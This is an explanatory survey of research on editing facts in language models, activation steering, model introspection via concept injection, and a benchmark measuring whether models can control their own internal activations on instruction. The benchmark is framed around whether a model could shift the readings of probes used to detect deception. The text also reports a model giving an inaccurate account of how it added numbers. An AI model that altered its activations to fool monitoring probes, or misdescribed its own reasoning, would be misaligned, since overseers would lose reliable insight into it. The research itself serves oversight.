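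Recent work has made the strong version harder to defend. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a model represents bell-shaped probability distributions with activations that lie on a curved surface. Probes that each cover a small region read this surface very well, but a single direction for the whole surface does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that many features are close enough to linear to be useful.

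The shape of a concept's representation affects how easily the concept can be edited. If a concept occupies several directions, removing one may leave most of it in place. If a network arranged the hours of the day in a circle, pushing an activation in a straight line from three o'clock toward six would move it off the circle, to a point that represents no hour.

### Overwriting one association

The best-known method for overwriting a single fact came from an attempt to find where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran each prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, here "Space Needle". In a third run they kept the noise but reset one internal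 vector to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector evidently carried the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. The components that process each position separately contributed most to the recovery at this location, and attention contributed little.

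Meng and colleagues then treated one of these components as a memory. Its weight matrix W receives a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject, and produces a vector Wk, the value, which carries information about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute its key k\* by averaging over short texts that end with the name. They then search for a value v\* that makes "Paris" likely without much changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally they replace W with a new matrix:

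new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes which keys the layer usually receives. The formula makes the layer map k\* exactly to v\* while changing its usual outputs as little as possible. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The formula also shows what happens to everything else in the layer. For any other key k, the output changes by

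(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the intended change, and the fraction is the share of it that reaches the other concept. Suppose C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike and so drops out of the formula. If the edited key is (1, 0) and another concept has the key (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so the other concept's output moves by 60 percent of the intended change even though the edit wasn't meant to affect it.

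A better C can prevent this if there are few keys to protect. If (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are the only keys and the layer receives them equally often, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), the same as the "cat" probe above. Its product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so the edit doesn't affect the other concept. But if the layer also receives a third key, (0, 1), just as often, the second concept's output moves by 37 percent of the intended change, and the third's moves by 29 percent in the opposite direction. With only two numbers per key, no edit can change the first concept's output and leave both of the others unchanged. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a real layer probably also has far more associations to keep separate.

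In the original tests, ROME looked very precise. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model ranked the new answer above the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For other subjects to which the old answer still applied, it ranked the correct answer higher 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing and 40.4 percent after ordinary training on the new fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

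Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored, since edits worked best in roughly the layers their tracing had picked out. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with edit success for individual facts and found that a fact's location was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. This can happen because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes, even if no one has located the fact. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, list difficulties like this mismatch among the reasons why methods of this type become unstable over many edits.

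The best layer to change may also differ from one edit to the next. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layers separately for each edit instead of using a fixed set, and reports improvements in average accuracy of up to 14 percent. The method differs from earlier ones in other ways too, so the choice of layers may not explain all of the gain. Still, a system that had correctly located its concept of a planet would also need a way to determine which weights to change.

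### Consequences that don't follow

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince as an example to explain its tests. If someone edits the model's answer about Prince's sibling, the model should also change its answers about that sibling's profession, the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name), and the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

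Some consequences of an edit depend on a further assumption. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives an example in which an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, but the model still names Rose as Alice's mother. The answer should have changed under the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, but real families don't always follow this rule. Even a perfect editing method would therefore need a way to determine which background beliefs to hold fixed.

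*SUIT* (2025) compares three editors on 100 single edits: MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers; AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to directions not used by the keys it should protect; and SUIT itself. On questions that require a logical consequence of the edit, the editors scored between 19 and 26 percent. With AlphaEdit and SUIT, the model always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject. When the question identified the subject through a second fact, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", all three editors scored zero.

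Edits also change things they should leave alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editors on GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7 percent went from right to wrong. These results are not directly comparable with ROME's much better original ones, because the original test checked other subjects, whereas the RippleEdits benchmark also checks other facts about the same subject. ROME finds its key from the subject's name alone, so editing the fact about Prince's sibling changes the vector from which the model also retrieves his mother.

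Huang and colleagues found more damage where the keys of the edited fact and the protected facts were closer together, as the overlap example would suggest. They did not vary the distance themselves, so the closeness may not be the cause. Their method plans the edit together with its consequences and the facts to protect, and refuses about 4 percent of requests as too risky. On an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it scored 72.1 percent on logical consequences, compared with 63.1 percent for the best competitor. But all the editors in this comparison received the related facts along with the edit, so they had to insert the consequences, but the model did not have to work them out.

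### After thousands of edits

Someone who revises many concepts also needs the model to keep working after a long series of edits. Ma and colleagues made between 17,000 and 20,000 edits to each of several models, in batches of 100. On Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored zero on all four benchmarks, even on the facts they had inserted. Their own method, StableEdit, scored between 79 and 98 percent on the inserted facts. After 500,000 edits on one benchmark, it still scored 74.5 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for the unedited model.

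StableEdit and similar recent methods rescale each edit using running statistics from all the earlier ones. This keeps the changes to the weights moderate in size and makes successive changes nearly perpendicular, which reduces interference between them. Early edits also make later ones more successful, because they improve the statistics. Whether many edits cause collapse now depends on the method, although collapse once looked like a general weakness of weight editing.

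Models still have difficulty reasoning with inserted facts. In one test on Mistral 7B, StableEdit raised accuracy on the inserted facts from 39 to 79 percent. On questions that required reasoning with those facts, the edited model scored 37 percent, only about 7 points higher than with a version of the method that left the model almost unchanged.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, found a similar gap with a stricter test. Many evaluations give the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer and check only whether it predicts the next one. Jung and colleagues instead had the model write the whole answer itself, which lowered AlphaEdit's score on the original prompts from 91 to 60 percent. Their method, GLIME, repeats some earlier edits during each new one and trains the model to prefer better answers to unrelated prompts. The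 table gives the percentage of correct answers from an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model after all the edits in a benchmark. A "multi-step question" combines an edited fact with other facts.

| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Multiple choice | Multi-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 43.4 | 7.9 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 18.4 |

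When Jung and colleagues left out the training on unrelated prompts, GLIME still scored 82.6 percent on the original prompts, but its multiple-choice score fell to 1.4 percent. A model can thus repeat an inserted fact almost as reliably as before but be unable to use it in another format. This failure matters more than a failure to repeat the fact, because the definition of revising a concept includes the inferences a representation supports.

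### Editing a fact and revising a concept

All these experiments change facts about particular things. An edit to Prince's sibling should leave the concept of a sibling, and the inferences the model draws from it, unchanged. To revise the concept of a planet to cover every round body that orbits the Sun directly, an editor has to change how the model classifies Pluto, Eris and Ceres. The model also has to apply the new rule to bodies not mentioned in the edit, such as one a user has just invented. It should stop saying there are eight planets but still call the Moon a moon. Editing a list of known bodies one by one would not by itself give the model a rule for new ones.

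Applying ROME to the word "planet" might not help. The method uses the subject of a sentence as the key, so the edit would mainly affect sentences about planets in general, such as "A planet is a body that…". It might not affect "Pluto is a planet", whose subject is Pluto. Meng and colleagues report that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the reversed sentence require separate edits. A model might therefore recite the new definition of a planet correctly but still classify bodies as it did before, as people sometimes do with a definition they have accepted.

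The standard benchmarks would hardly reveal this, since they consist mostly of separate facts about named people, places and things. Jung and colleagues note that their evaluation covers only facts unrelated to one another, and Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it applies ROME and other editors to moral judgments, mainly in GPT-2 XL. But its version of ROME takes the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action, so each edit attaches a new judgment to one kind of action. Such an edit may leave the concept of wrongness unchanged, just as a person may keep the same concept when she changes her mind about whether a certain lie was wrong.

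A direct test would be to edit a concept using a few examples of the new version, then check unfamiliar cases on both sides of the new boundary, inferences that should change, and neighboring concepts that should not. None of the experiments above does this. Their results for facts give some reason for pessimism, because revising a concept requires the kind of generalization that current editing methods handle worst.

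### Steering the activations

Long series of weight edits are hard to keep stable, so some researchers leave the weights unchanged. The method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) retrieves the relevant new facts, rewrites the user's question using them, and makes the old answer less probable as the model generates text. The 2023 study that introduced the RippleEdits benchmark found that a simple method that puts the new fact in the model's context scored best on it.

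Activation steering also avoids changing the weights. Researchers add a concept direction to the activations, as they do when they test whether a network uses a concept, but the aim is now to control the model's behavior. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, review more than 130 papers on steering and related methods. In a typical case, a vector v for honesty comes from comparing prompts that tell the model to be honest with prompts that tell it to lie. The activation x for each new input then changes as follows:

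new x = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. The method needs few examples, adds almost no computing time, and can be switched on or off for each request.

Overlap is a problem here too, because editing one concept also changes the scores of concepts with overlapping directions. With v = (0.6, 0.8), adding v once to the activation (2, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the concept's score from 2 to 3. It also raises the score of a concept with the direction (1, 0) from 2 to 2.6. Removing the first concept completely from the original activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the other concept's score from 2 to 0.8. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that simultaneous interventions can also strengthen or cancel one another.

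How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Wehner and colleagues find that steering usually does little damage to a model's general abilities and often controls behavior better than prompting or further training. But they say that to be ready for practical use, steering must become more reliable, work better on long texts and unfamiliar inputs, handle several concepts together, and preserve general abilities more consistently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the effect of steering often grows steadily with its strength, but only over a limited range.

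Adding a concept's vector activates the concept without changing it. For example, adding a planet vector may make the model write more about planets, whatever the subject, but it doesn't teach the model to count Pluto as a planet and exclude the Moon. When researchers stop adding the vector, the model processes the next input as it did before.

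## What a model can detect of its own representations

A model has to identify the right representation before it can change one of its own concepts on purpose. It could record its activations and search them as a researcher does, but it would have an advantage over the researcher only if it could detect some of its representations directly while running. A model's descriptions of its thoughts don't show whether it can do this, because it may have learned to produce them from human writing.

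### Privileged access

A system has **privileged access** to one of its states if it has information about that state that an observer can't recover from the system's inputs and outputs alone. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a weaker standard for introspection in language models: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report.

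A model's reports about its sampling temperature show why this may be too weak. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The network gives each token a score, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to

exp(score / temperature)

If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88 percent at temperature 1 and 73 percent at temperature 2. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed the scores, so information about it reaches the network only through the tokens already chosen. If a model writes a wild sentence and then correctly reports a high temperature, the report meets Comsa and Shanahan's standard, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. But Siyuan Song and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), found that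 models were inferring the temperature from the text, as any other reader could. They proposed counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider without special knowledge could do with the same amount of computing or less.

Even a task defined in terms of a model's activations may not require the model to have access to them. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a factual question and contradicting evidence, such as a text claiming that Rome is the capital of France. They measured inside the network how strongly it favored each answer and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing 30 labeled examples, the models could predict the group for new cases with some success. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a simple classifier that saw only the two names in each case, such as "France" and "Rome". On the measure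 for the correct answer, the classifier labeled 50 percent of cases correctly for Llama 3 70B, compared with 46 percent for the model itself. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57 percent and the model 48 percent. The classifier had more examples to learn from, but its success shows that a model could do the task without any access to the strength of its beliefs.

Felix Binder and colleagues reported more favorable results. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. It predicted that behavior better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. Song and colleagues replied that models predict similar models well, and that every model is most similar to itself. In their own tests, models' judgments about whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities no better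 than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Concept injection

A model's self-report is hard to check without independent knowledge of the model's state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by putting a known concept into the model's activations, a method he calls concept injection. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

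He first builds a vector for a word such as "constellations". The model receives the request "Tell me about constellations", and he records the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply begins. He then subtracts the average for 100 other words:

v = activation for "constellations" − average activation for the other words

Next, he adds αv to the residual stream at the same layer, as in ordinary steering, during an unrelated conversation. He has already told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half the trials. He then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the reply.

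Another model grades the answers. A trial succeeds only if the reply is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injected thought before or while first mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has started to write about constellations could work out the answer from its own text. In one failed trial, the model said it detected nothing, used "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

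Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best combination of layer and injection strength. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey ran 50 trials per combination for each model, so 20 percent is about 10 successes, and selecting the best combination probably makes the figure a little too high. Still, none of the released models gave a false positive in 100 trials without an injection. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

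The models usually did not detect concepts injected at low strength, and at high strength the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, one model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Some concepts went undetected even at strengths where others were detected. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey checked whether the vectors just make a model more likely to say yes. He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The model might also have reported detecting a thought because that gave it an opening to talk about the injected concept. Lindsey therefore ran another version that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was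 still 18 percent. But detection depended heavily on telling the model about injections. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that it had recognized the concept.

Another of his experiments is closer to ordinary use. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the "bread" vector while the model was processing the original sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore relied partly on what it had represented before the word appeared to judge whether it had meant to say it. The best layer for this effect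 was only a little over halfway through the network, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

### A mechanism and a hidden signal

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude models, but several groups have repeated the experiment in models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts and worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They broke the model's activations down into features, simpler components that are easier to interpret, and traced how an injection changes the model's answer.

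Just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features can respond, each to a push in a particular direction. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers. Some relate to the injected concept, such as geological features for "granite", and others don't. Together, the evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of features in later layers, the gates, which promote the answer "No" by default. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

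The model did not have this ability after its initial training on text, when it claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. The false claims disappeared after further training turned it into a chat model. Macar and colleagues also studied OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training. They found that its ability appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it. As far as anyone knows, models never encounter injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

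The low detection rates partly reflect what models have learned to say about themselves. Macar and colleagues suspected that chat models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but also raised false claims from zero to 7.3 percent. They also trained a single vector to improve the reports. Adding it to the activations in every trial raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used in its training, without any false claims.

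Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model could use only the information its attention components had stored about earlier tokens. With a simple prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 0.8 and 39.9 percent. Even when the final answer was no, the layers shortly before the output often favored yes.

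The information did not have to describe the experiment correctly. Some prompts falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, when they had only changed its activations. With the explanatory document, Qwen's accuracy was 84 percent under the false description and 70 percent under the true one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Nobody can yet explain why the models respond to wording in these ways. There is also no sign that Qwen could tell a temporary change in its activations from a lasting change in its weights, which is the difference between engaging a concept and revising it.

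Researchers can also train the ability directly. According to the summary by Macar and colleagues, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent with brief fine-tuning. Their models named 71.2 percent of concepts absent from the training, again without false claims, but became less reliable at refusing requests. Rivera's original experiment used a model with only seven billion weights, so the ability doesn't require a very large network.

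### Detecting a concept or only a disturbance

Yes-or-no questions can overstate how well a model detects changes to its own representations. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect strong injections in its first layer with 97 percent accuracy. But the same injections pushed it toward "yes" on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. In the strongest case, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" shifted by 3.19 on the question about injections and 3.22 on the factual questions. The shifts were nearly identical at all 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, so they give no evidence of detection.

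Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that a model can't answer correctly just by tending to say yes. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly in up to 88 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, the model identified the stronger injection in up to 83 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected after the first several layers. In a version with five sentences, attention in the layer right after the injection always shifted most toward the affected sentence. Ordinary attention may therefore be enough to find that sentence, and the model can answer either question without identifying the concept the vector represents.

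Greater uncertainty could also produce false signs of detection. If an injection raises the entropy of the model's answers, spreading probability more evenly among them, "yes" becomes more likely wherever the usual answer is a firm no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on questions with clear answers, so their injections did not make the model uncertain about everything. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. The shift on the question about injections reached 39.1 points, but with some prompts it was smaller than the shift on the confusing questions. Uncertainty may well explain part of the effect in open models, because a model has probably learned no firm answer about whether someone has injected a thought.

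A system has to identify the concept it has detected before it can revise it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected vectors for 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the injected concept was, whereas a model that partly recognized "volcanoes" might be expected to guess "lava" or "mountain". Correct guesses don't prove recognition either, because adding a volcano vector makes a model more likely to write about volcanoes even if it hasn't recognized the injection.

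These models also made strange claims under injection. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt like it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it does detect some injections, even after allowing for its tendency to say yes. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

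In a further experiment, Lederman and Mahowald showed the model the concept's name before the question by replacing its reply "Ok" with the injected word, for example "Bread". This raised the rate of correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and the rate of detection by up to 11.4. Correct naming rose more than detection at every layer in both models. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was from whatever information is available. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people often invent plausible explanations for their own behavior.

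Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Because the answer was a digit, a tendency to write the concept's name could not directly produce it. With the best of 24 prompts, a late layer favored the correct number 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The network evidently kept information about some of the concepts. However, the researchers acknowledge that the injected pattern may simply have persisted and matched an item on the list, without the model recognizing it as injected.

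Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an odd input by adding trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own state as well as react to it. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size, and it would often be right without representing its state. Lindsey sets a similar requirement and acknowledges that he has not directly shown that models meet it.

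Control over a concept may not require a model to represent its own representations. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without representing its own measurements, and a model could pass the target test with an equally simple signal, as long as it indicated which concept was active. The evidence that models often can't identify the concept therefore counts more against control than their failure to distinguish injections from odd prompts.

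### Describing behavior acquired in training

An injection changes activations temporarily, but a concept's boundaries depend on the weights. Research on behavioral self-awareness comes closer to testing a model's access to its weights. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky options, then asked them to describe their attitude to such choices. The models answered that they were risk-seeking, although the training had not taught them to describe themselves. A model fine-tuned on insecure code described its own code as insecure.

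Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made the test quantitative by fine-tuning GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options according to random numbers that set how much each attribute counted. The models could then report these numbers fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Since the numbers were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge. But Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have learned facts about themselves during training and later recalled them, rather than observing their own decisions as they made them.

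Atticus Wang and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and taught it to seek risk by training only a vector that they added to its activations. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey sees this as a sign of an introspective mechanism like the one in his own experiments. But a vector that makes a model favor risky options may simply make it favor words about risk too, including when it describes itself. The vector would then cause an accurate self-description without the model examining anything.

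Suppose fine-tuning has widened a model's concept of a planet to include Ceres. When a user asks whether the model counts Ceres as a planet, it can answer just by classifying Ceres. The philosopher Alex Byrne describes a similar procedure in people, who can find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A model could map much of a concept's boundary by testing itself on many cases. This would be useful for revising the concept, but it isn't privileged access, because anyone could ask the model the same questions and get the same answers.

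### What a model's reports leave out

When a model describes how it reached an answer, it may describe a method it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The model had learned to explain addition from human writing but had developed its own way of adding during training, and nothing in that training required the two to match.

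The same problem could affect concepts. If a model recites astronomers' definition of a planet but classifies bodies by how often their names appear in lists of planets, that definition is a poor guide to what needs changing.

A model can report its active concepts more easily than its methods. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports that only a limited set of a model's representations can be put into words. The title refers to Bernard Baars's theory of the human mind, in which many processes run separately and only the contents of a shared workspace are widely available for reasoning and speech. If models have a similar division, better questions alone won't get them to report everything they represent.

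A model can sometimes report a concept that is active and has a name. None of these experiments shows that it can read its weights, although researchers have trained models to explain some changes to weights. Activations also reveal little about a concept's boundaries. When a model processes a sentence about Saturn, its direction for planets may be strongly active, but this doesn't show whether a sentence about Ceres would activate it too. That depends on how the weights would process the Ceres sentence.

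Defects in a model's learned concepts are probably harder still for it to detect. The best-supported detection mechanism responds when activations differ from what the model would normally produce in that context. A flawed concept learned in training is part of the model's normal activity, so the mechanism would not respond to it. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find such a defect by comparing the concept with a standard.

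## Changing activations on instruction or from feedback

A model that could detect one of its concepts would still need some way to act on it. The simplest way is to make the concept temporarily more or less active while the model runs. Some researchers name a concept and tell the model to think about it. Others show the model a score computed from its activations and let it work out how to change the score. Most models follow the instructions, but they have very little success changing the scores.

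### Copying a sentence while thinking about something else

Lindsey asks a Claude model to write a given sentence, such as "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories", and to think about aquariums while it writes. For comparison, he also tells it in a separate condition not to think about aquariums. The model should write only the sentence in both cases, so any difference between its activations on the copied words comes from the instruction, not the text.

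He builds a vector for "aquariums" as he did for concept injection, but this time he injects nothing. At each token of the copied sentence, he computes the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Vectors for unrelated words provide a baseline.

All the Claude models represented the word more strongly when Lindsey told them to think about it than when he told them not to. The representation peaked on a few tokens, in no obvious pattern. The gap between the two conditions typically opened in the second half of the network and narrowed toward the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still above its baseline in the final layer, which he compares to an impulse to say it. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the representation had faded by then, so it had practically no effect on the output.

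Lindsey also told Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded if it thought about aquariums, and the results were very similar to those from a direct instruction.

### A benchmark for 25 open models

Developers use probes to check models for problems such as deception, so they need to know whether a model can change a probe's readings. Partly for this reason, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned Lindsey's test into the Activation Controllability Benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They ran it on 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion weights, using 50 neutral sentences and ten concepts such as bread, volcanoes and denim.

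Their basic measurement is the projection of an activation onto the concept direction:

projection = length of the activation × cosine similarity

For each sentence, they average the projection over the copied tokens. They then compare an instruction with no instruction using a sensitivity index called d′:

d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

Suppose the projection onto "bread" averages 2 when there is no instruction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 50 sentences. If it averages 7 when the model is told to think about bread, d′ is (7 − 2) / 0.5 = 10. d′ can be this large even if bread doesn't dominate the activations. None of the sentences has anything to do with bread, so the projection may vary little between them, and a small standard deviation makes d′ large.

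The benchmark has six measures. Engage is the d′ for "think about bread" at the layer where it is largest, and it ranged from 0.74 to 16.06. Choosing the largest value means that even a model with no ability would tend to score slightly above zero. Suppress is calculated the same way for "do not think about bread", and is positive if the concept falls below the level it has when there is no instruction. Most models scored close to zero, and the best scored 1.45.

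For Dial Rank, the researchers ask the model to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, then calculate how well the order of the projections matches the order of the requested intensities, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Several models scored 0.95 or higher. The measure ignores the size of the steps, so a model could get a perfect score with tiny changes. Requesting an intensity with a number worked more reliably than describing it in words, and telling Mistral Small 3.1 to think "intensely" about a concept weakened its representation.

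Temporal Control tests whether a model can think about the concept only at the beginning, once in the middle, or only at the end of the sentence. Models did best at the end and were much less precise when they had to start after the fourth word or stop halfway through.

Coverage is the Engage score for the kind of word where the effect is weakest. The effect was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the", perhaps because copying them uses less of the network's capacity. But when Kowalski and colleagues asked models to represent the concept only on punctuation or only on adjectives, almost none could.

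Layer Targeting tests whether a model can think about a concept only at a layer specified by number. No model could, and the highest score was 0.054. The residual stream may make this hard, because it carries whatever a layer adds into later layers.

To combine the measures, the researchers convert each to a scale on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They then calculate

S = 2 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆)^(1/6) − 1

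For Llama 3.1 8B, the six converted values are about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. Their product is 0.207, the sixth root is 0.77, and S is 0.54. A model with full marks on four measures and no ability on Suppress and Layer Targeting would score 0.59, so Llama is near the limit for a model with those two weaknesses. However, full marks on Engage, Temporal Control and Coverage are set only slightly above the best results among these 25 models.

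| Model | S | Engage | Suppress | Dial Rank | Temporal Control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 3.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.351 | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.346 | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 3.99 | 0.96 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 0.271 | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 3.72 | 1.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.249 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 0.16 |
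| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.136 | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.059 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

The table shows seven of the 25 models, including the best and the worst, and leaves out Layer Targeting, which was close to zero for all of them. A model's size is a poor guide to its score: the best model is one of the smallest, and the largest scores about half as much. In most families, newer models do worse than older ones. Lindsey also found a larger gap between "think" and "don't think" in older and less capable Claude models. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may weaken this kind of control, or that control now takes subtler forms that the benchmark misses.

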